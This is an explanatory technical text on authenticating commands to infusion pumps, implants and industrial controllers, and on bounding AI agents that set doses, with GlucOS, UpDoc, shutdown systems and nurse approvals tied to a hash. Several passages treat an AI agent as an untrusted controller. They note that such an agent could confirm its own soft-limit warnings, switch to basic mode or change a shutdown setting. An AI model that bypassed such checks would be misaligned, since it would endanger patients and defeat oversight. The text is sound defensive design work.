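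The pump saves the counter before it changes the rate. If it saved the counter afterwards, a power cut between the two steps would let the same command take effect twice. Because it saves the counter first, a power cut can leave the pump at the old rate with the counter already used, so the server has to read the actual rate before it retries. A retry is also less risky if the command is "set to 2.5" rather than "raise by 0.5", because setting the same rate twice changes nothing.

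Checking the expiry requires a reliable clock, and a pump may lose the time when its battery runs out. The pump can instead send the server a random number, which the server includes in the tag. A recorded command can't contain the new number. This method requires an extra message before every command.

A full tag often takes 16 bytes, which is long compared with a command of a few bytes, so designers of small radio devices sometimes shorten it. A random guess at a 4-byte tag succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A 4-byte tag is probably secure enough if the pump stops accepting commands after a few wrong tags, but then an attacker can send wrong tags to block the real server.

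A valid tag proves only that a program with K made the command, so an attacker who takes over the pump server can make valid tags for any rate. The pump could guard against this by checking the physician's signed permission itself, but it would need the hospital's public keys and a way to confirm which patient it is connected to.

### Why encryption alone can miss a changed dose

Many encryption methods combine the message with a stream of secret bits. Where the secret bit is 1, the sender flips the message bit, and where it is 0, the sender leaves it alone. The receiver generates the same stream and flips the bits back. Suppose the pump stores its rate in tenths of a unit, so that 2.5 is the number 25:

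```
rate of 2.5, stored as 25             00011001
secret stream                         10110100
encrypted rate                        10101101

encrypted rate with five bits flipped 01001110
secret stream                         10110100
rate after decryption                 11111010  = 250, or 25.0
```

Anyone who guesses that the rate is 2.5 can work out which five bits to flip without knowing the secret stream. The pump then decrypts the altered message without detecting the change. Some other encryption methods scramble a whole block when one bit changes, which makes it harder to produce a chosen rate, but the pump may still accept the scrambled number.

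Authenticated encryption both hides a message and detects changes to it. Two common versions, AES-GCM and AES-CCM, use AES, the standard method of encrypting with a shared key. Bluetooth Low Energy uses AES-CCM. The server encrypts the drug and the rate, then attaches a tag that covers both the encrypted data and any fields that must stay readable, such as the pump's identity. If the tag doesn't match, the pump discards the whole message.

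Both versions need a number that never repeats under the same key. If the server uses the same number for two commands, an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted texts to cancel out the secret stream. With AES-GCM, the eavesdropper may also be able to forge tags. The command counter can serve as this number, but if an engineer restores a pump server from last week's backup, the counter would start repeating old values, so the server needs new keys before it sends anything.

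Authenticated encryption doesn't stop replay, because a recorded message still has a valid tag. The pump needs the counter and the expiry either way.

### Device keys

If 200 pumps shared one key, anyone who extracted it from a discarded pump could command the other 199. A separate key for each pump limits the damage to that pump. The server can compute each key from a master key and the pump's serial number, which avoids storing 200 keys, but anyone who stole the master key could then compute them all. A hospital can keep the master key in a hardware security module, a device that computes keys and tags on request and never releases the master key. A small security chip can protect the pump's own key in the same way. As with the credential proxy, this hardware prevents an attacker from copying the keys, but an attacker who controls the pump server can still request tags from the module.

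Somebody also has to put the first key into the device. A technician can load a hospital pump's key over a cable. Implants are harder, because a hospital that has never treated the patient may need to reprogram their pacemaker immediately. One idea is to make a key from a signal in the patient's body, such as the heartbeat, which the implant and a device touching the patient can both measure.

Marín's doctoral thesis, *Security and Privacy of Implantable Medical Devices*, proposes a design of this kind for a base station in the patient's home. It identifies serious weaknesses in two published protocols that rely on body signals, and concludes that the designers of most existing protections of this type have underestimated attackers. For neurostimulators, which send electrical pulses to the nervous system, Marín proposes passing the key through the patient's skin, which conducts electricity.

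### Insulin pumps and implants

Early wireless devices had little of this protection. In 2008 academic researchers gained control of one model of implantable defibrillator by replaying recorded radio messages, and by 2011 others had taken similar control of an insulin pump. Marín's thesis later examined defibrillators whose manufacturer had disguised the format of the radio messages. The format could still be worked out, and the findings applied to at least ten models then on sale. Working out a secret format exposes every device that uses it, whereas a hospital can replace a stolen key.

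Artificial pancreas systems link a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and control software. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 14 vulnerability reports, 92 recalls and 2.73 million adverse event reports for these systems over about a decade. The vulnerabilities include missing encryption or authorisation. The recalls and adverse events include accidental faults, so the totals don't measure how often anyone has attacked a pump.

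Manufacturers left cryptography out because it drains the battery. Marín Fàbregas, Singelée and colleagues (2016) tested how far that reason holds. They studied a widely used insulin pump and found that it used no standard cryptography, sent health information unencrypted, and was completely vulnerable to replayed and forged messages. They then designed a protected, AES-based protocol with an energy-saving message format and ran it on a 16-bit processor similar to the pump's. According to Marín's thesis, they built several versions and measured the extra energy that computing and radio used in both the pump and its remote control. They also looked for ways to reduce the energy used for communication, since every added byte keeps the radio on for longer.

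Other experiments on small hardware suggest how much delay encryption and authentication add. *A Secure Proxy-based Access Control Scheme for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) used a battery-powered sensor node in place of an implant. Encrypting with AES took 2 milliseconds and computing a MAC over a 78-byte message took 47 milliseconds, both too short to matter for insulin delivery.

Which cipher uses the least energy depends on how the manufacturer builds the device. In *IMD Security vs. Energy* (2019), AES used more energy than ciphers designed for small devices when it ran as software, but less than any of them on a dedicated circuit. Adding a public-key exchange, which lets two devices agree on a key without sharing a secret beforehand, used another 1,457 microjoules. The study describes this as a significant increase that partly justifies manufacturers' reluctance. But it looks small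 over a device's lifetime. Ten exchanges a day for ten years would use about 53 joules, or roughly 0.5% of a pacemaker battery that stores 10,000 joules.

An attacker could drain the same battery in about 80 days by forcing the implant to run the exchange once per second. As one defence, the implant can power the authentication with energy it collects from the other device's radio signal, and switch to its battery only after that device has proved its identity.

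Newer pumps can authenticate their controllers. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump*, a 2018 description of the Omnipod DASH, explains that each disposable pump sets up encryption and authentication when the patient activates it, and then responds only to its paired controller. But not all pumps have this protection. According to a 2024 review, *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*, the radio and Bluetooth links on these devices offer authentication and encryption only as optional features. The review also warns that when dosing software runs in a smartphone app, a corrupted download or another app could compromise it. If the app holds the pump's key, malicious software that controls the app can send commands with valid tags.

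### Signed updates and attestation

A pump's checks are only as reliable as the software that performs them, so the pump also has to verify new software before installing it. A signature suits this better than a MAC. Thousands of pumps can hold the manufacturer's public key, and extracting it from one of them doesn't help anyone forge an update. An update then works like this:

1. The manufacturer computes a hash of the new software and signs it together with the pump model and a version number.
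2. The pump checks the signature with the public key it received at the factory.
3. It checks that the update is for its model and that the version number is higher than the current one.
4. It stores the new software beside the old and, once it is no longer treating a patient, restarts.
5. At each start, permanent code checks the software's signature again before running it. If the new version fails its self-test, the pump returns to the old one.

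The version check prevents a form of replay in which an attacker reinstalls an old, signed version with a known fault. It also means that if version 8 turns out to have a dosing error that the self-test missed, the manufacturer can't send out version 7 again and has to sign the old code as version 9. The signature doesn't show whether the code is free of errors. Anyone who steals the manufacturer's private key can also sign harmful software for every pump of that model.

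Attestation lets the hospital confirm that a pump is running approved software. It works much as it does for cloud hardware, except that a security chip in the pump signs the hash of the start-up software and the pump server checks the hash against a list of approved versions. The server first sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the hash, so that a compromised pump can't reuse a report from before the compromise.

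A pump with an unknown hash might contain malicious software, or a technician might have updated it before anyone added the new hash to the list. The server can refuse to send the pump new commands but let the current infusion continue. This kind of attestation doesn't detect an attacker who changes the program in memory after it starts. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) covers software integrity, updates, authentication and cryptography.

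### Industrial equipment

Many industrial controllers still use protocols with no authentication. Modbus, from 1979, is typical. A Modbus message contains an address, an instruction and a value, such as "set valve 3 to 40% open", but nothing that identifies the sender. Some versions add a checksum to catch transmission errors, but it uses no secret key, so anyone who changes the value can compute a matching checksum.

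The designers of the control protocol assumed that only trusted machines would share the cable. That assumption fails once the plant connects its control network to office computers, and an AI agent that sends commands adds another such connection. If the agent's computer can reach the controller directly, the controller will accept its messages whether or not the gateway has approved them.

Several of these protocols now have secured successors:

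| Protocol | Original protection | What the secured version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus | None | An encrypted connection in which both ends present certificates, which can also specify the sender's role |
| DNP3, common in electricity and water supply | None | A random challenge that the sender of a critical command must answer with a MAC; no encryption |
| OPC UA, a newer protocol | Signing and encryption built in | Nothing further, but the operator can switch both off |

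The DNP3 extension leaves out encryption because data such as valve positions is rarely secret, and a forged command does far more harm than a disclosed one. Unencrypted messages also make it easier for engineers to diagnose faults.

Where a controller can't run a secured version of Modbus, a plant can put a small security device in front of it that checks the tag on each command and passes the plain Modbus message to the controller. The cable between them stays unprotected, so they belong in the same locked cabinet. Purdue University's *New firewall to safeguard against medical-device hacking* describes a similar arrangement for patients, a 2012 prototype called MedMon, which a patient could wear as a necklace to guard an existing insulin pump without changing it.

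Speed is a bigger constraint in electrical substations. When a relay detects a short circuit, it sends circuit breakers a message to open. Under IEC 61850, the international standard for substation communication, the fastest of these messages must get from one device's software to another's within 3 milliseconds, including processing at both ends.

This deadline leaves no time to set up a connection or answer a challenge, and the relay sends the same message to several devices at once. A 2007 companion standard, IEC 62351-6, specified signatures using RSA, an older public-key method that typical relay processors took too long to compute. The 2020 edition uses MACs instead.

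Even a MAC is fast enough only on suitable hardware. The sensor node that needed 47 milliseconds to compute one would take more than 15 times the 3 milliseconds allowed. AES took it 2 milliseconds, which would leave only 1 for everything else. Modern relays have much faster processors, and some have circuits for cryptography.

Using a MAC for a message with several receivers also means they all share the sender's key. Any receiver, or an intruder who extracts the key from one breaker's controller, could then forge a message from the relay. Signatures would prevent this, but the substation uses a MAC because it is faster.

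The relay also repeats its message several times in case a copy is lost, so receivers can't treat every repetition as an attack. Each repeat has a new sequence number with the same tag protection, which lets a receiver distinguish it from a replayed recording.

### Equipment that outlives its security

Hospitals often keep infusion pumps for ten years or more, and plants may keep controllers for twenty. A controller from 2006 may have no spare memory for cryptography and no way to store a key safely, and its manufacturer may no longer write updates. Plants can also be slow to install available updates, because installation may mean stopping production.

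Sometimes the only remedy is to replace the device. In 2019 Medtronic recalled older MiniMed insulin pumps in the United States because it couldn't adequately fix their wireless security with an update. Patients who continued using them had to rely on precautions such as keeping the pump within their control and watching for unexpected doses.

Devices may also stay in service so long that a cryptographic method that was secure at purchase weakens before they are retired. The usual concern has been quantum computers, which could break RSA and similar public-key methods if engineers build large enough ones. They threaten AES and MACs much less. To replace the vulnerable methods, NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

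### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

AI has added a second reason to replace older cryptographic methods. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that researchers at the two companies, working separately, discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. They found them during tests of unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the methods themselves and have been there from the start. The companies said they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

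The two companies did not name the affected algorithms, explain how much easier an attack becomes, publish their methods or give exact dates of discovery. A hospital can't tell from this whether its pumps are affected. The advice to adopt post-quantum standards suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key methods, because the standards replace those methods, but neither company has confirmed it.

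The National Security Agency (NSA), which advises on protecting the most sensitive United States government networks, had issued guidance three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods not approved for government use, including some widely used to protect websites and software signatures. The agency did not say anyone had broken them. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, for systems that can't be upgraded yet.

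Anthropic published other cryptographic results before the December disclosure. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature method called HAWK and on a version of AES with fewer rounds. Neither attack affected a system in use, so a pump that uses full AES was not at risk from them. In late November, the company published work on lattices, the area of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Matishak and Martin quote its conclusion that the results have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

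NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its standards, but still called for a faster transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. For a pump that will be in use until 2040, the lattice work is a reason to prepare to replace its algorithms more than once. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA also wants operators to build systems whose algorithms they can swap.

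### Replacing an algorithm in a device already in use

For a pump that checks its updates with an older public-key signature, the change would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer lists every place where the pump and its server use a public-key method. These may include the update check, the start-up check, attestation and key agreement. Command tags made with a shared key can usually stay.
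2. Engineers test whether the new methods fit the pump's memory, processor, battery and radio.
3. The manufacturer sends an update, signed with the old method, that contains a new public key and the code for checking new signatures.
4. The hospital installs it on each pump between patients and confirms the installed version.
5. Once the pump and its server both support the new method, the manufacturer or hospital switches off the old one. If the pump continued to accept both, an attacker could simply use the weaker.

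In the third step, the manufacturer has to send the update before attackers can forge the old signature, and nobody can know in advance when that will be. The pump trusts the update only because of that signature. Once attackers can forge it, the pump can't distinguish the manufacturer's update from an attacker's, so a technician would have to install the new key by hand.

Signature size may also be an obstacle. A signature from a common older method takes 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420. Over the implant radio in *IMD Security vs. Energy*, which transfers about 265 kilobits per second, sending the ML-DSA signature would take 73 milliseconds instead of 2. That hardly matters for an update of several megabytes, but it would noticeably increase the battery energy used to sign every short command. SLH-DSA signatures are larger still, at 7,856 bytes or more,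 but they don't depend on lattices and their public keys take as little as 32 bytes, which makes them a reasonable choice for updates.

Some devices can't complete the change. If the factory wrote the start-up check into permanent memory, the device will always accept the old signature, whatever updates it receives. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A hospital buying pumps now can ask whether the manufacturer can replace the start-up check and how much spare memory the pump has for larger keys.

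The NSA also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. This matters more for patient records than for pump commands, because a recorded HIV result could still harm the patient in 2036, when a command to set the rate to 2.5 would have little value. The greater danger to the pump is a forged update, because an attacker's software can ignore the tags, the counter and the pump's own dose limits.

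## Checking that an authorised dose or setting is safe

A pump that checks every tag and counter will still run at a harmful rate if a permitted agent requests one. Those checks protect the command's integrity but don't test its validity, meaning whether it is right for the patient at that moment.

The table shows what happens to two requests from the insulin agent while the pump is running at 2.0 units per hour. In this example, the pump also has a built-in insulin limit of 15 units per hour.

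| Check | Request for 25 | Request for 2.5 while blood sugar is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or tag | Passes | Passes |
| Permission to set this patient's pump | Passes | Passes |
| Physician's limits: at most 10, in steps of at most 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Pump's own maximum | Fails | Passes |
| Limit calculated from the latest readings | Fails | Fails |

The physician's limits stop the request for 25, with the pump's own maximum as a backup. Only a limit calculated from the latest readings stops the request for 2.5.

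### Dose limits in hospital infusion pumps

Most hospitals already use pumps with a drug library, which lists each drug's standard concentrations and fixed dose limits. If a nurse enters a dose beyond a soft limit, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can override. The nurse can't override a hard limit, and has to either enter another dose or program the pump in basic mode, where no drug limits apply.

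Fixed limits catch large errors much better than small ones. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (2022), Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues tested soft limits for a newborn intensive care unit in Helsinki before the unit adopted them. They set each limit 10% above the highest usual dose, then programmed deliberate errors for two imaginary babies. The pumps gave a warning for all 32 tenfold errors, but for only 38 of 64 twofold and fivefold errors. When the researchers entered one drug's rate for another drug, the pumps gave a warning in 24 of 98 cases.

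The smaller errors got through because the usual doses cover a wide range. For some babies, the usual dose of the painkiller fentanyl ranged from 0.5 to 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, and the limit was 2.2, so a baby who needed 0.5 could receive four times as much without a warning.

Staff also override most of the warnings they get. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. The pumps gave about 33 alerts for every 100 infusions programmed through the drug library, and staff overrode 96.4% of the alerts that could be overridden. The most common alert came from a limit on the size of a single rate change, the same kind of rule as the physician's maximum step of 1. Staff overrode 97.8% of these alerts, probably because they often change a rate sharply on purpose.

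Staff reprogrammed the pump after an alert in about 3% of infusions, and hard limits accounted for 68% of these corrections. The records don't show how many of the original doses would have harmed a patient, or how many overrides were mistakes. Souza and colleagues all work for the pump maker Baxter, and their data cover only 2014 to 2020.

Hard limits can stop some very large errors. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers five units in Bogotá, where pumps blocked 5,589 attempts to exceed a hard limit during 2023. One attempt would have given the sedative midazolam at 200 milligrams per hour, when the limit was 15. But staff ran 34% of the infusions in basic mode, where the limits don't apply. 2023 was the drug library's first year in use, and the institutions in Souza and colleagues' study used basic mode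 for only about 4% of infusions.

Even in library mode, the limits depend on correct patient information. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, a report from an expert panel, notes that pumps rely on the user to connect the infusion to the right patient.

Soft limits need a different design when an AI agent sets the rate, because there may be nobody at the pump to read the warning. If the agent can confirm the warning itself, the limit won't stop it from setting a wrong rate. A hospital could have the gateway refuse any request beyond a soft limit or send it to a nurse. The hospital would also have to block the agent from using basic mode.

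### Pairing a complex controller with a simple one

A fixed limit has to be wide enough for the patients who need the highest doses, so it is too loose for most others. A limit calculated from one patient's current readings can be much tighter. Engineers can get such a limit by pairing a complex controller, which they don't trust, with a simple one that they do. This design is known as the Simplex architecture. Applied to the insulin agent, it would work like this:

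1. Both controllers receive the latest blood sugar reading.
2. The agent proposes a rate. It may use meal plans, clinical notes and its own forecast.
3. The simple controller calculates a rate with a short formula, using only measured blood sugar and the insulin already given.
4. Ordinary software compares the two rates. If they are close enough, it sends the agent's rate to the pump. Otherwise, it sends the nearest rate within the permitted distance of the simple controller's.

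Suppose blood sugar is falling and the simple controller calculates a rate of 1.5. If the final rate may differ from this by at most 0.3, the software reduces a request for 2.5 to 1.8. This keeps the rate close to one calculated from the patient's current readings, unlike cutting a request for 25 to 3.0 at the gateway. The software should still report a request for 25, since it suggests that the agent is faulty.

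The simple controller must be safe when it runs alone, and it must take over early enough to recover from whatever the agent has already done. This is hard with insulin, because a pump can't remove a dose it has delivered. The bound must therefore count insulin that is in the body but has not yet taken effect.

### GlucOS: bounding an insulin controller

In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) built a paired controller for people with type 1 diabetes. A phone app receives a reading every five minutes from a sensor under the skin and controls a wearable pump. The complex controller is a neural network that anticipates meals. The work predates most of today's AI agents, but the bound doesn't depend on how the complex controller reaches its dose, so it could in principle apply to an agent too.

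The bound assumes that all correct controllers deliver about the same total amount of insulin over a long enough period, and differ only in when they deliver it. The neural network may therefore give insulin before a meal raises blood sugar, but the app lets it get ahead of the simple controller by at most three hours' worth of background insulin. People with type 1 diabetes need this background insulin even when they don't eat, because the body keeps producing glucose. If the expected meal never comes, that glucose should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

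For a person who needs 1 unit of background insulin per hour, the allowance is 3 units. If the simple controller requests 1 unit per hour and the network requests 4, the difference between their totals grows by 0.25 units every five minutes and reaches the allowance in an hour. The app then holds the rate within the bound. In practice, the difference would reach the allowance sooner, because the simple controller lowers its request as unused insulin builds up.

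Venugopalan and colleagues tested the bound on 21 simulated patients. They measured the share of time that blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dl (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). The American Diabetes Association recommends a share of at least 70%. The researchers multiplied the network's doses by ten to imitate an attack.

| Controller | Average time in the target range |
|---|---|
| Sound network, no bound | 88.44% |
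| Sound network with the bound | 86.84% |
| Simple controller alone | 82.48% |
| Tenfold overdose with the bound | 78.22% |
| Tenfold overdose, no bound | 0% |

Without the bound, the simulated patients spent all their time with dangerously low blood sugar. With it, their average time in the target range stayed above the recommended 70%, although they still did worse than with the simple controller alone. Venugopalan and colleagues don't report how much of the remaining 21.78% was spent with low rather than high blood sugar, which matters because low blood sugar is the more urgent danger. They also tested only extreme attacks.

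The bound reduces the benefit of a good network, and the loss was greatest in adolescents. Their time in range was 81.98% with the simple controller, 85.23% with the unbounded network and 82.38% with the bounded one.

A second check covers the driver, the software that translates doses into the pump's messages. The app first registers the intended dose, such as 2 units, with a small checking program between the driver and the pump. The program compares each outgoing message with the registered dose. If the driver adds, changes or drops a command, the program blocks further commands and hands control to the user. However, if the driver drops an order to cancel a dose, the program sends the cancellation to the pump itself, because waiting could let too much insulin through.

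To test this check, the researchers attached a real pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver to tamper with its commands. The program caught every change and raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

The third check compares the change in blood sugar that the app predicts from the insulin already given with the change the sensor measures. If blood sugar falls at least 30 mg/dl (1.7 mmol/L) per hour faster than predicted, the app stops the insulin. If the mismatch lasts more than two hours, the app alerts the user and switches to manual dosing. For smaller mismatches, it raises the blood sugar target by up to 10 mg/dl. This check can catch problems not caused by the software, such as exercise or a pump needle that has entered a vein.

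Only one person used the full system to deliver insulin. In one week with the neural network, this person's time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% under the simple controller, and the bound limited the network 27.1% of the time. Over a separate 90 days, the mismatch reached the threshold 9.0% of the time, but never for longer than 65 minutes at a time. The researchers and the user traced all five of the longer episodes from the latest week to exercise.

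Another six people used only the app's warnings. The app fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and extends it 15 minutes ahead. Over two months, these users' average time with low blood sugar fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. There was no comparison group, so the warnings may not explain the whole improvement.

GlucOS assumes that nobody has tampered with the glucose sensor, the pump or the messages between them and the phone. Its mathematical proofs allow for the sensor maker's stated measurement error, but not for a false reading outside that range. A hospital also couldn't use the same three-hour allowance for intravenous insulin, which acts within minutes, whereas insulin given under the skin can take up to six hours to act fully. The same extra amount given intravenously could cause harm much faster.

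Later research has tried to prove stronger guarantees. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) describes an insulin controller that provably keeps blood sugar within set bounds, as long as meals and differences between patients stay within assumed limits. In its main simulations, including those with patients who did not match the controller's assumptions, blood sugar never left the bounds. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) covers the related problem of detecting when a device is operating outside the conditions its designers expected, using an artificial pancreas as an example.

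### UpDoc: a conversation with fixed dosing rules

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, in December 2025. The app tells patients how much insulin to inject and doesn't control a pump, so a person carries out every change. It also separates conversation from dosing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a conversation service, called the UpDoc Agent, and a separate clinical service.

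The summary doesn't mention a language model, but the company, UpDoc (2026), announced in June that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautions that the announcement might be about a newer version than the one cleared in December. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* treats the announced and cleared software as the same product, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

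On that reading, a dose change works as follows:

1. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, injections and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad. A glucose meter can also send readings directly.
3. The language model turns the conversation into structured data, such as a number and a time.
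4. Fixed rules calculate the next dose from the data and the clinician's plan. By default, they change it by no more than 20% at a time, though the clinician can set a different limit.
5. The app gives the patient the new dose.

If the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan does cover it, the app may change the dose or lock, depending on the plan. According to the company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, these rules prevent dose increases when a patient reports new symptoms. The app can lower a dose every day, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. It can raise a dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin.

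The company submitted software and cybersecurity tests, a risk analysis, and usability studies with patients and clinicians. It did no clinical testing for the clearance, which FDA granted because it judged the app substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator. Innolitics traces UpDoc's origins to a randomised trial of voice-based insulin management at Stanford, which ended in 2022, but FDA did not base its decision on clinical results. The clearance therefore provides little evidence about how patients fare with the app or how often it misinterprets what they say.

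Innolitics argues that the main risk in this design is the language model passing on the wrong facts. If a patient says "118" and the model records 180, the rules could correctly calculate an increase that the patient doesn't need. Averaging several readings would reduce the effect of one such error. A missed symptom may be more dangerous. If a patient mentions feeling shaky in the middle of a story about lunch and the model doesn't record it, the app won't lock. Reading the recorded facts back to the patient before calculating a dose would catch some of these mistakes.

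FDA also approved a plan that lets the company make certain changes without a new application. These include raising the highest dose a clinician can configure and changing how the app defines symptoms such as those of low blood sugar. The dosing logic must remain deterministic.

More autonomous systems are in development. UpDoc (2026) announced in September that ARPA-H, a United States health research agency, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme aims to build agents for heart patients that can write and modify prescriptions, with a "supervisory agent" to check that their recommendations are safe. If the supervisor is also a large AI model, engineers won't be able to verify it the way they can the simple controller in GlucOS.

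### Independent shutdown systems in plants

Chemical plants and refineries separate control from protection more strictly than most medical devices do. One system keeps a reactor at its working temperature, say 150°C. A second system does nothing until the temperature reaches 180°C, then closes a fuel valve. The second system has its own sensors, controller and valve, so a fault in the first shouldn't disable it.

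Suppose the control system fails dangerously once in 10 years, and the shutdown system fails to respond to 1 in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that both systems rely on the same temperature sensor, and that this sensor causes a tenth of the control failures. Once in 100 years, the sensor will read too low and disable both systems. With the other failures included, an accident happens about once in 92 years.

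Plants often use three sensors and shut down when at least two show danger. If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing the danger, and the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss it is about 0.03%. A false high reading from one sensor also can't stop the plant, which matters because shutting down and restarting have their own risks.

This protection failed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005. A level gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. A switch independent of the gauge should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position. The tank overflowed, and the explosion that followed injured more than 40 people.

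Attackers can also target the shutdown system. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malicious software on its safety controllers. Staff had left a physical key on the controllers in the position that allows reprogramming. The attack was discovered because the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. An AI agent that adjusts a plant's settings should therefore have no connection that would let it change the shutdown temperature or disable the shutdown system.

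A shutdown system measures the process itself, so it can respond to a wrong command, a stuck valve or a forged message. An infusion pump's dose limit checks only the rate, so the pump will keep running at a permitted rate while the patient's blood sugar drops. The third check in GlucOS is closer to a shutdown system because it is based on the effect on the patient, but it uses the same sensor as the controller.

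### Wrong limits and bad readings

A limit can be wrong because of the same mistake it is supposed to catch. In GlucOS, the insulin allowance depends on the person's background rate. If somebody enters that rate as 10 instead of 1.0, the allowance rises from 3 units to 30. When Venugopalan and colleagues checked their code with mathematical proofs, they found nine bugs. The core dosing algorithms were correct, but parts that had seemed less critical, such as user settings, had errors.

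Bad sensor data can cause errors in both controllers at once. If a sensor always reads 3 mmol/L too high, both controllers will request too much insulin, so the bound won't help. Comparing predicted and observed blood sugar may not help either, because the comparison uses changes in blood sugar, which a constant error doesn't affect. An occasional finger-prick test would reveal the error because it doesn't depend on the sensor.

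Attackers might alter the readings. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists weaknesses in glucose meters and Android phones that could lead to wrong and possibly fatal treatment. The affected products include d-Nav, the calculator that FDA compared with UpDoc.

A sudden false reading is easier to catch. When a nurse draws blood from the arm with the glucose drip, the result jumps without any meal or change in insulin to explain it. The gateway could block any increase in the insulin rate after such a jump until a second sample confirms the result.

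### Too little treatment

Upper dose limits can harm a patient who needs more than usual. Kuitunen and colleagues used only soft limits because newborns in intensive care occasionally need more than the usual maximum dose. A hard limit would have prevented more errors, but it could also have blocked necessary treatment.

Stopping a drug can be dangerous too. Noradrenaline keeps up the blood pressure of patients in shock, and some could die within minutes without it. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, a study of systems that adjust such drugs, suggests that a malfunctioning pump could switch to a fixed rate within set limits and sound an alarm. In an industrial plant, closing the fuel valve is usually safe, but for many patients no single setting is always safe.

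UpDoc's lock involves a similar trade-off. High blood sugar can make a patient thirsty, and if the clinician's plan doesn't mention thirst, reporting it locks the app even though the patient may need more insulin. The patient then has to wait for a clinician. That is reasonable if the clinician responds the same day, but less so over a long weekend.

Limits can also guard against doses that are too low. Infusion pumps can have lower limits, and the GlucOS bound guards against both underdoses and overdoses. When Venugopalan and colleagues made the neural network give too little insulin, the bound reduced the harm much as it did with overdoses.

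### Small steps that add up

Limiting each dose change doesn't limit the total increase. With UpDoc's default limit of 20% per change, a dose of 20 units that rises by the maximum every three days would reach about 124 units after 30 days. Each increase would follow the rules, so only the clinician's maximum dose would stop the rise.

A limit over a longer period may only slow the increase. If the insulin agent may raise the rate by at most 2 units per hour in any two-hour period, it can still go from 2.0 to the ceiling of 10 in eight hours, before its 12-hour permission expires. The GlucOS bound is stronger because it compares the insulin delivered with what the simple controller would have given. An agent that keeps raising the rate without a medical reason uses up its allowance, however small the steps. A hospital could also require the physician to review the patient once the rate has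 doubled.

Two airliner crashes show that repeated small adjustments can be deadly when a sensor is wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. The function could move the tail's control surface by only 2.5 degrees at a time, but it could act again after the pilots had corrected it. In 2018 and 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, and 346 people died. Boeing changed the function to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they indicate the nose is too high.

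## Human approval, emergency access and failure of the control

When fixed limits aren't enough to determine whether a request is safe, the gateway can hold it and ask a person to approve it. This works only if somebody answers in time and notices any problem with the request. The hospital also needs a way to bypass the restrictions in an emergency, and a plan for when the gateway is down.

### Holding a request and tying the approval to it

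Suppose the hospital adds a rule that a nurse must approve any insulin rate above 3.0 units per hour. The pump is running at 3.0, and the agent asks for 3.5. The gateway could handle the request like this:

1. It checks the call against the policy and saves a complete copy, including the patient, the pump and the new rate.
2. It tells the agent that the call is waiting. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, the agent can do other work in the meantime.
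3. It builds an approval card from the saved values and computes a hash of them.
4. The nurse reads the card and approves it on a phone. The phone signs the hash, together with a random number and an expiry time.
5. The gateway checks the signature and the expiry, and marks the approval as used.
6. It compares the saved call with the patient's latest readings and, if nothing important has changed, sends it to the pump server.

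The agent never sends the call a second time, so it can't replace 3.5 with 8.0 after the nurse has approved. The last step is needed because the patient's condition can change after the approval. If the nurse approved 3.5 when blood sugar was 14 mmol/L and a new reading shows 9, the approval should lapse. An approval for intravenous insulin might sensibly last five minutes, whereas an approval to order a routine blood test could last all day.

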